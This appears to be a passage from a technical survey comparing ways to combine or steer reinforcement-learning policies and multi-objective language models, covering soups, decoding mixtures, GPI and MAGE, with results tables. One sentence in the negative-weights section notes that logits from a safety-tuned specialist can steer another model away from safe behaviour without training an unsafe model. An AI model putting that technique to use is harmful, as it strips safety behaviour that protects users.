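A least-squares fit treats all errors alike, although an agent's behaviour depends mainly on which states have the highest reward. For example, let the features be (1, x), where x is a position of −1, 0 or 1, and let the rewards there be 1, 0 and 0.5. If 2% of the data come from position −1 and 49% from each of the other two, the fitted rewards are −0.25, 0.10 and 0.45, so the agent goes to 1 instead of −1. A code with a negative slope would send it to −1.

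Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, address this with a method called BLS, published in October. They first prove a bound on the value lost by using the optimal policy for a fitted reward:

loss ≤ (difference in state visits) × (largest error in the fitted reward)

The loss is therefore zero if the fitted reward is exact, or if the policy visits the right states despite a wrong fit. The right visits are unknown in advance, so BLS instead divides the data into high-reward and low-reward states, then adjusts the code to raise the fitted rewards of the first group above those of the second. A penalty keeps the result close to the least-squares fit. The adjustment takes about a second and requires no new experience.

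OGBench is a set of simulated tasks. In the nine used here, the agent earns a reward only for reaching a goal. The table shows success averaged over five ways of learning features.

| Method | New episodes per task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Least-squares projection | 0 | 28.7% |
| ReLA | 20 | 20.8% |
| LoLA | 20 | 27.7% |
| BLS | 0 | 35.1% |

Both online searches did worse than the projection they started from, the reverse of what Sikchi and colleagues found. This is probably because 20 episodes contain very few rewards to guide the search when only reaching the goal is rewarded. For FB alone, BLS raised success from 40.8% to 44.8%, although it did worse than the projection on two of the nine tasks. Gains were generally smaller on tasks with frequent rewards, but performance still improved on 42 of the 45 humanoid tasks.

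One manipulation task gives especially clear evidence that a network can produce better behaviour than the projected code elicits. With FB, the projected code succeeded 7.6% of the time, and BLS raised this only to 9.6%. ZOL, which corrects for the difference between the states in the data and those the policy visits, reached 33.5% with the same frozen network. Over all nine tasks, however, ZOL was no better than projection (40.2%).

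Adding features widens the span in principle but can worsen the fit. On one maze task, projection succeeded 74.3% of the time with 50 features and 9.2% with 500, while BLS stayed near 80% or above throughout. Tu and colleagues kept the number of reward samples fixed, so the fit with 500 features may have had too little data.

BLS cannot distinguish between states that share the same features. In the three-state example, it would favour states two and three over state one. The agent would then go to state two if that is easier to reach, or to state three, the worst outcome, if the success rates are swapped.

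### Collecting many behaviours from one network

All these methods look for one code per task. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2026) instead collects as many different good behaviours as it can. It describes each behaviour by two measurements, divides the possible values into a 50 × 50 grid, and keeps the best code found for each cell. New candidates come from small random changes to the stored codes. A robot with a broken leg could use such a collection to switch to a gait that avoids using that leg.

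They compared searching 50-number codes with searching the roughly 20,000 parameters of small policy networks, using 200,000 evaluations each. The code search did modestly better on two simple walking robots. In a maze and in a task with a cube, every parameter search filled few cells and scored close to zero, while the code search still found many good behaviours. Starting the parameter search from networks trained on the same data did not solve this problem, so pretraining alone does not explain the difference.

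Blending two stored codes and rescaling the result to the usual length improved the search further, most of all on the two hard tasks. Blending two stored sets of parameters gave no consistent benefit. The parameter result is weak evidence about rewarded soups, because the networks blended here had evolved by mutation and were not fine-tuned copies of one large pretrained model.

The experiments also support the distinction between whether a network contains a behaviour and whether a method can find it. The search reached nearly its final quality after about 40,000 steps of FB training, while the policies returned by projection kept improving long afterwards. Bendib and colleagues suggest that the network acquires a variety of behaviours early and learns to estimate their values accurately later. The search needs only the variety, because it runs each candidate and measures the result.

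The training data limit that variety. Models trained on random exploration gave better collections than models trained on expert data, which cover fewer situations. As long as the network stays frozen, a search can find only behaviours that at least one of its codes produces.

### Language models with preference weights

For language models, the code is usually a list of weights, such as 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness. The developers choose the rewards in advance, so users can specify a weighted sum of those rewards without projection error, but they have no weight to adjust for a quality the developers left out, such as humour.

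Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024) developed an early general framework of this kind in *Conditional Language Policy*. Like a rewarded soup, its main version combines separate parameters for each objective. Unlike a rewarded soup, it repeatedly samples preference weights during training and improves the combined model on the rewards summed with those weights, so the parameters are trained to work in combination. The preference weights can also go into the prompt as text. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts such mechanisms to control how much risk a model takes.

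Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, use only the prompt. Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw random weights and write them in front of the prompt.
2. Generate two responses.
3. Score both with every reward model and add up the scores using the weights.
4. Apply a DPO update that makes the response with the higher total more likely.

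They compared this with soups on an assistant task and on Reddit summaries, using two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 and about the same total computation. The prompted model's front dominated that of rewarded soups whose specialists were trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, but not that of soups whose specialists were trained with online DPO. The online DPO soups had a very wide front and the highest score on each single objective, but they offered worse compromises because each specialist did badly on the reward it had not trained on. Much of the prompted model's advantage over rewarded soups may therefore come from online DPO rather than conditioning.

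The distribution of preference weights used in training also affects which behaviours a network can reach. On the assistant task, drawing mostly extreme weights produced a model that was either helpful or harmless, with nothing in between. On summaries, drawing mostly balanced weights made the model respond almost identically at every setting. So a network may accept any preference weights as input and still have only one or two distinct behaviours.

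### Asking for a particular balance

White's example showed another weakness of training on weighted sums. When a front is a straight line, nearly every set of weights selects one end. He, Yang and colleagues saw this in *One Model for All* (April 2026), using a simple game where an agent can catch fish or gather wood. Policies trained on weighted sums mostly collected one or the other. Their method, MOC, adds a penalty when the average rewards are too far from the weights themselves. A user who sets weights of 0.3 and 0.7 is then asking for rewards in roughly that proportion, and MOC delivered them in the game. Because the penalty compares rewards directly with weights, the result depends on the scale of each reward.

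For Llama language models, He and colleagues put the weights in the prompt and trained one model on eleven settings. They measured the hypervolume, which for two rewards is the area of outcomes that at least one setting matches or beats, counted from a fixed reference point. MOC averaged 12.198 and rewarded soups 7.502. Most of that gap comes from one pair of rewards:

| Rewards | MOC | Rewarded soups |
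|---|---|---|
| Humour and helpfulness | 14.176 | 6.100 |
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | 10.220 | 8.905 |

The soups were almost as easy to steer as MOC, however. The rank correlation between the requested and actual balance was 1.00 for MOC and 0.98 for the soups, so the actual balances fell in nearly the requested order for both. MOC also responded sensibly to weights it was not trained on, although all of these lay between weights it was trained on.

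### Training the adapters together

Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, published in November, come closest to a direct test of what joint training adds to interpolation. Their method, LambdaMix, gives a frozen language model one low-rank adapter per objective. For weights λ₁ and λ₂, each adapted matrix is

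W(λ) = W₀ + c·(λ₁·B₁A₁ + λ₂·B₂A₂)

where W₀ is the original matrix, each product BA is an adapter's change and c is a constant. This is ordinary weight interpolation between two adapters. What differs is the training, in which the mixed model writes the responses, the same weights combine their rewards, and the update changes both adapters.

LambdaMix was tested with four models on two tasks, balancing helpfulness against harmlessness and solving maths problems while following formatting instructions. On both tasks and all four models, it had a higher hypervolume than every method that merged separately trained adapters. It also beat the versions that received the preference weights in other ways, including MOC. Merging used 64,000 training responses in two runs, while LambdaMix used 32,000 in one. A method that routes between separate experts did better than LambdaMix only on Olmo 3 7B.

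The next table shows results on the first task when training kept one or both sets of weights fixed at one half. All four versions use the same adapters and the same base model, Qwen3.5-9B, and were tested on the same eleven mixtures. Each range is the highest average score minus the lowest.

| What varied in training | Hypervolume | Range in helpfulness | Range in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
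| Adapter mixture and reward weights | 0.874 | 1.93 | 1.98 |
| Adapter mixture only | 0.814 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Reward weights only | 0.796 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Neither | 0.820 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

The formula for mixing adapters is therefore not enough to make a model steerable. Varying only one of the two gave ranges nearly as narrow as varying neither. Karouzos and Aletras suggest that training different mixtures towards one fixed balance may make them behave alike. Separately trained specialists behave differently, but their training never includes the mixtures that users will run.

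Results were closer on a third task, rewriting comments to hide clues about the writer while keeping the wording. On Qwen3.5-9B, a version of LambdaMix without one of its normalisation steps scored 0.438, the expert router 0.429 and standard LambdaMix 0.386. Plain interpolation remained competitive at some balances between the two objectives. All three tasks had only two objectives. A soup still has the practical advantage that a developer can add a specialist later without retraining the others.

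Average scores can also hide reversals in single answers. For one question about manipulative marketing, the harmlessness score fell from 10.6 to 5.8 when the weight on helpfulness was raised from 0 to 0.5, then rose to 7.8 when the weight was raised to 1.

### What else a selected behaviour brings

A user who picks a code by its results on some inputs also gets whatever the network does with that code on other inputs. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (July 2026), Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues built language models in which this has drastic effects. Their models begin each response with a name, which determines the behaviour that follows. Users don't set a code, but reinforcement learning changes how often each name appears.

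In the basic experiment, every multiple-choice question carries the label A or B. A policy called Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while a policy called Bob does the opposite. Fine-tuning Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, on equal numbers of examples from both produced something close to a per-response mixture, with each name appearing about half the time.

They then rewarded correct answers on A questions only. The model came to respond as Alice nearly every time. Accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%, and accuracy on B fell from 40% to zero. The questions were the same under both labels, so the model had not lost the ability to answer them. Training on B instead made the model respond as Bob and reduced accuracy on A to zero.

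A small calculation shows why. Let policy i have weight wᵢ in the mixture and average reward rᵢ on the training inputs, and let r̄ be the mixture's average reward. If the weights come from a softmax over scores, gradient ascent changes the score of policy i at the rate

wᵢ·(rᵢ − r̄)

When Alice and Bob have equal weights and average rewards of 0.6 and 0, Alice's score rises at a rate of 0.15 and Bob's falls at the same rate. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the weight of every policy with less than the highest reward goes to zero. If several policies tie for the highest, the one that starts with more weight gains on the others. The formula does not include behaviour on B questions, so the reward cannot protect it.

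The effect also appeared with 20 policies, each answering three of six labels. Rewarding answers on labels A, D and F selected the only policy that answered all three, and accuracy on the other labels fell to zero.

In another experiment, the labels were the years 2024, 2025 and 2026, and each policy answered questions up to its own year and refused later ones. After training on 2025 questions, the 2025 policy accounted for 81% of responses, and after further training on 2026 questions, the 2026 policy accounted for 96%. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout, because no policy in the mixture answered them and changing the weights could not produce an answer.

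These models are artificial, since the researchers built in both the refusals and the names. But accuracy on the untrained label also fell to zero when two different sets of exam questions replaced the labels, and with three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. The drop was less complete when the policies differed in reasoning language instead of name. After training on B selected the policy that reasons in Chinese, the model sometimes reasoned in English on A questions and occasionally answered them correctly.

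## The four routes compared on the same task

The differences between the routes are easiest to see when all of them start from the same specialists. Suppose a model has to give one of three answers, which two objectives reward as follows:

| Answer | Objective one | Objective two | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| B | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

C is the best answer when the weight on objective one is between 0.25 and 0.75. The reference policy gives each answer a probability of 1/3. The library holds one specialist per objective, each optimal under a KL penalty with β = 0.1. The specialist for objective one answers A 99.3% of the time, C 0.7% of the time and B about twice in a billion answers. The specialist for objective two does the same with A and B swapped. A policy trained on the equally weighted average of the two rewards would answer C 98.7% of the time.

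### Three answers by every route

Both specialists give C a probability of 0.7%, so an arithmetic mixture also gives it 0.7%, whatever the weights. The mixture's average reward is about 0.003, compared with 0.493 for the retrained policy.

A geometric mixture with equal weights gives C a probability of 98.7%, the same as retraining would. The square root of the product of the two specialists' probabilities is 0.007 for C but 0.00005 for each of A and B, because for each of those two answers there is a specialist that almost never gives it.

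Averaging parameters has the same result if the parameters are the logits themselves. The specialists' logits are (10, −10, 5) and (−10, 10, 5), and their average is (0, 0, 5). But suppose the network computes C's logit as the product of two parameters and stores the other two logits directly. The specialists can then behave exactly as before and still merge very differently:

| Specialist one | Specialist two | Merged parameters | C's merged logit | Probability of C |
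|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1) | (5, 1) | (5, 1) | 5 | 98.7% |
| (5, 1) | (−5, −1) | (0, 0) | 0 | 33% |
| (5, 1) | (−0.5, −10) | (2.25, −4.5) | −10.1 | 0.002% |

In the last row, the merged policy splits its answers between A and B and earns about zero on both objectives. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) warns that merging the weights of specialists that differ too much can produce a policy that does badly on every objective.

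Each answer ends the task, so its action value is its reward. Averaging the two specialists' values gives 0, 0 and 0.5, and the agent picks C. Taking the maximum gives 1, 1 and 0.5, and the agent never picks C. The maximum is the right rule for a user who would be happy with either objective, but not for one who wants both.

A network with one latent code per specialist has no code for C. A network conditioned on preference weights can have one if its training included weights near one half. If it trained only on weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the best policies it could learn would give C about 5%, and its response to a weight of 0.5 would depend on how it generalised.

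This problem is unusually easy because the model makes only one choice. Suppose instead that an answer takes two tokens, and the first either commits the model to C or leads to a choice between A and B. The reference policy still gives each complete answer a probability of 1/3. Both specialists now choose C's opening token only 0.7% of the time, so a token-by-token geometric mixture does too. The specialists differ only on the second token, after C has been ruled out. Correcting the mixture by selecting among complete answers would require generating about 150 of them, on average, to get one C.

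Averaging the specialists' optimal values fails as it did at the fork in the earlier example, because each specialist assigns a value of 1 to the opening token that leads to A or B. Generalized policy improvement (GPI) assigns that token a value of 0, because the averaged reward is 0 whichever specialist makes the next choice. GPI therefore opens with C.

| Method, with equal weights | C as a single token | C when answers take two tokens |
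|---|---|---|
| Retraining on the averaged reward | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| Arithmetic mixture | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Geometric mixture, token by token | 98.7% | 0.7% |
| Averaged parameters, if equivalent to averaged logits | 98.7% | 0.7% |
| Average of the optimal values | Picks C | Misses C |
| Maximum of the optimal values | Misses C | Misses C |
| GPI with values for the new reward | Picks C | Picks C |
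| One code per specialist | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Code for preference weights, well trained near 0.5 | 98.7% | 98.7% |

### Specialists that never give the best answer

The single-token geometric mixture relies on very small probabilities, which real training may not get right. If each specialist gave the other's top answer a probability of 0.01% instead of two in a billion, each specialist's expected reward would fall by only about 0.0002, but the mixture's probability of C would fall from 98.7% to 25%.

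Shi and colleagues prove a bound for imperfect specialists. If every log probability is within L of its optimal value, the mixture's KL divergence from the optimal policy is at most 2·e^K·L, where K limits how far the specialists have moved from the reference policy. In the example K is about 7.2, so even an error of L = 0.01 gives a bound of 28. The reference policy's divergence from the optimum is only 2.2, so the bound is informative only for specialists that stay close to their starting point.

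Without the penalty, one specialist always answers A and the other always answers B. The product of their probabilities is then zero for every answer, so the geometric mixture is undefined. No rule that takes only the policies as input can guarantee the best policy at equal weights. If C earned −0.5 on both objectives instead of 0.5, the specialists would be exactly the same, but the best policy would avoid C. Such a rule must therefore give C the same probability p in both cases. It falls short of the best average reward by 0.5·(1 − p) when C earns 0.5 and by 0.5·p when C earns −0.5, so the shortfall is at least 0.25 in one of the two cases.

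Theorem 3 of Shi and colleagues extends this argument to a wide class of penalties of the form β times the average of f(π/π₀) over outputs of the reference policy. The usual KL penalty has f(x) = x·log x. Its slope becomes infinitely steep as x approaches zero, so the best policy never rules out an answer that the reference policy allows. A function with no finite slope at zero is called a barrier function. The chi-squared penalty, f(x) = (x − 1)², is not one. With β = 0.05, it makes both specialists in the example fully deterministic, while a KL penalty with the same β leaves C with a probability of 0.005%. In principle, a geometric mixture can recover C from that probability.

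The theorem shows that without a barrier, any rule for combining the reference policy and the specialists can fall arbitrarily far short, both in reward and on the penalised objective. The proof uses at least four answers. Two specialists each give one fixed answer, and the proof places a good shared reward on whichever remaining answer the rule makes least likely. The specialists do not change, because their own answers earn even more. With four answers, the rule can give the rewarded one at most half the probability, and scaling up the rewards makes the shortfall arbitrarily large.

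Shi and colleagues apply the theorem to soups as well as to decoding. Strictly speaking, a soup's inputs are parameters, which could contain information about the rewards that can't be recovered from the policies. But plain averaging can't extract that information and use it to produce the right answer.

The theorem does not apply to stored values, because they include the rewards of answers that a specialist never gives. For example, values of (1, −1, 0.5) and (1, −1, −0.5) produce the same deterministic policy but give C different averages. The values must be accurate for C, and they may not be if the specialist rarely tried C in training. The theorem also does not apply to a network conditioned on preference weights, because it trains on the blended reward.

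### Decoding against soups and retraining

Real language model specialists usually share a pretrained starting point, so merging their parameters and mixing their logits should differ less than in the worst rows above. Shi and colleagues compared their multi-objective decoding with rewarded soups and retraining, using specialists built from LLaMA-2 7B. On Reddit summaries, decoding generally gave a better Pareto front than either alternative. On an assistant task, decoding beat soups for every pair of objectives among helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, but retraining beat decoding at balancing harmlessness with humour.

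Their headline result comes from combining all three assistant objectives. At equal weights, decoding had an average reward of 0.44, 12.8% higher than the soup's 0.39. Over ten weightings, decoding scored higher in seven and the soup in the other three, which all put a weight of at least 0.4 on helpfulness. The table shows five of the ten. Its last column shows the highest total any single specialist gets when the same weights are applied to its reported scores.

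| Weights on helpfulness, harmlessness, humour | Decoding | Soup | Best single specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.27 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.19 | 1.27 | 1.37 |

The best specialist beat both combinations at all ten weightings. At equal weights, even choosing a specialist at random for each response would average 0.41, slightly more than the soup. So the 12.8% advantage over soups is real, but it is weak evidence for combining these specialists at all if weighted reward is the only goal.

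However, the theory does not guarantee the highest reward. The mixtures may have moved less far from the reference policy than the specialists did, an effect that PoEM's strength factor corrects.

The results were more favourable to decoding in a test with specialists for helpfulness, complexity and verbosity that had stopped training early. At equal weights, decoding averaged 59.5 over five qualities, compared with 57.8 for the soup and 59.0 for the best specialist. Decoding also beat the soup with three other penalties, but with two of them it scored below the best specialist.

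Decoding can also combine models of different sizes, which a soup cannot merge. Shi and colleagues mixed a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter models, one tuned for safety and one for general quality. With weights of 0.75, 0.1 and 0.15, the mixture scored 45.1% on a coding test, compared with 41.7% for the coding model, and 44% on maths problems, compared with 33%. Roughly equal weights gave 48.5% on maths but only 22.0% on coding, lower than any of the three models alone. The mixture's coding score can therefore fall outside the range of its components' scores.

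Comparisons with retraining are more informative when they measure each behaviour as well as the total reward. Hamidieh and colleagues trained one maths specialist for correct answers and another for short ones, then trained policies directly on three blends of the two rewards. On each blend, the mixture of the two specialists came within 1.3 percentage points of the retrained policy's accuracy and within 15 tokens of its average response length. The best single specialist differed from the retrained policy by as much as 10 points or 88 tokens.

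They also combined a specialist in correct tool calls with a specialist in short reasoning. The mixture recovered the whole gain in reward at the three largest weights on short reasoning, but at the two largest its reasoning was shorter than the retrained policy's. At the smallest weight, the correctness specialist alone received nearly as much reward as the retrained policy, but its reasoning was longer.

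### Negative weights

A negative weight penalizes what a specialist learned to provide. With weights of 2 and −1 in the three-answer example, the combined rewards are 3 for A, −3 for B and 0.5 for C. A geometric mixture can represent the optimal policy for these rewards, because a negative exponent only divides by a probability. The arithmetic formula fails because it gives B a probability of about −99%.

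Shi and colleagues tested their helpfulness and safety models at weights from (2, −1) to (5, −4). Decoding produced coherent text at every setting, and its harmlessness score fell steadily from −8.3 for the helpful model alone to −14.9 at the most extreme setting. Its helpfulness score rose from 7.3 to 8.7, then fell to 7.5. The soup produced coherent text at (2, −1) but not from (3, −2) onwards.

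Someone who can run a specialist model trained for safety and read its logits can therefore steer another model away from safe behaviour without training an unsafe model.

### MAGE: merging first, then guiding

*Merge and Guide* repeated the comparison with the same base model and reward models, and found that decoding and soups performed almost equally well. It also introduced a hybrid called MAGE. MAGE first builds a policy for the user's weights using the Bone Soups method, which merges specialists trained on blends of the rewards. During generation, it then multiplies each token's probability by exp(γ·V), where V is the token's estimated value and γ sets the strength of the guidance.

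The merged starting policy matters because a token that starts with a very low probability is hard to make likely by multiplication. In the single-token example, suppose the averaged values 0, 0 and 0.5 guide the specialist that prefers A. C starts out about 148 times less likely than A, so it becomes the most likely answer only when γ exceeds 10. With the uniform reference policy, any positive γ is enough. In a test that balanced faithfulness against summary quality, guiding a fixed model at different strengths produced a narrow cluster of results, while policies merged for each weighting covered a much wider front.

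MAGE can obtain its values in two ways. It can train a model for each objective that predicts, in a single pass, the final reward for every possible next token. It can also use the log-ratio between a specialist and the reference policy, which requires no extra training. MAGE can use either kind of value separately or merged.

The table shows the hypervolume of each front, where larger is better.

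| Method | Helpful and harmless | Helpful and humorous | Faithful and good summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 5.84 | 8.39 | 2.03 |
| Multi-objective decoding | 6.22 | 8.22 | 2.02 |
| Rewarded soups | 6.05 | 8.54 | 2.05 |
| Bone Soups | 6.87 | 9.46 | 2.56 |
| MAGE, separate trained value models | 7.18 | 10.95 | 2.58 |
| MAGE, merged trained value models | 7.04 | 10.09 | 2.50 |
| MAGE, merged log-ratios | 7.17 | 9.65 | 2.72 |

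Soups beat decoding on two of the three tasks and lost on the third, each time by less than 4%. Together with the earlier results, this suggests that neither method is generally better on specialists of this kind. Retraining scored low partly because its fronts had only five or six points, compared with seven to eleven for soups and decoding, and fewer points cover less area.

On two of the tasks, better specialists account for more of MAGE's advantage than guidance does. Bone Soups raised hypervolume by 11–25% over rewarded soups, and the best version of MAGE added another 4–16%. Guidance had its largest effect on helpfulness and humour. On summaries, guidance from merged trained value models did slightly worse than Bone Soups alone, possibly because faithfulness was the hardest of the five objectives for a value model to learn.

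Merging the value models usually performed almost as well as running them separately, although it reduced hypervolume by 8% for the trained models on helpfulness and humour. When GPT-4 replaced the reward models as the judge, MAGE with merged trained value models still had a better front than rewarded soups on both assistant tasks.

### Requirements and costs

Retraining needs a new training run for every weighting, whereas soups and decoding need one for each objective. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, each reinforcement learning run on LLaMA-2 7B took 18 hours on three GPUs. Covering eleven weightings of two objectives would take eleven runs with retraining but two with a soup or decoding.

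The methods differ in how many networks they run to generate each token. With M objectives, a soup runs one and multi-objective decoding runs M. MAGE runs two if it merges trained value models and three if it merges log-ratios, because a log-ratio also needs the reference policy. Without merging, these numbers rise to 1 + M and 1 + 2M. Each trained value model also took about 22 GPU hours to prepare.

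Storing specialists as low-rank adapters on one base model saves memory. *Evolutionary Soups* gives 14 + 0.19·N gigabytes for N specialists, compared with 14·N for full models, so twenty specialists need about 18 gigabytes instead of 280. A decoder still has to run every specialist, so Hamidieh and colleagues suggest training a single model to imitate a mixture chosen for deployment. Reinforcement learning could then start from that model and add only what the mixture lacks.

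| Method | Needs | Cost at run time | Reaches | Loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight interpolation | Parameters, one architecture and normally shared pretraining | One network | Compromises between similar specialists; a geometric mixture when the network is nearly linear | Optima off the interpolated line; most skills if the specialists are badly connected |
| Arithmetic mixture | Specialists' probabilities over shared actions | One network per step if it draws a specialist at random | Any action that some specialist takes, and new sequences if it redraws at every step | Actions that every specialist rarely takes |
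| Geometric mixture | Accurate probabilities, including small ones; for exact results, optimal specialists with the same reference policy and β | Every specialist with a nonzero weight | Actions that all specialists allow; the optimum for weighted sums of rewards over whole responses | Actions that one specialist rules out; at token level, choices that depend on later disagreements |
| Averaged optimal values | Accurate values for each old task, including for actions not taken | One set of values per specialist | Actions that no specialist prefers, when later choices do not conflict | Good options that look worse than a path leading to conflict |
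| GPI | The old policies' values for the new reward, often through successor features | One set of values per policy | At least the return of the best policy in the library, and sometimes new paths | Paths that require a later action no library policy takes |
| Latent code | Training a single network across its codes | One network, plus any search for a code | Behaviours that training has tied to some code | Behaviours without a code, or whose code nobody can find |
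| MAGE | Bone Soups specialists and a value model or log-ratio for each objective | Two or three networks with merged guidance | A wider front than merging alone on most tasks tested | Tokens to which the merged policy gives almost no probability |
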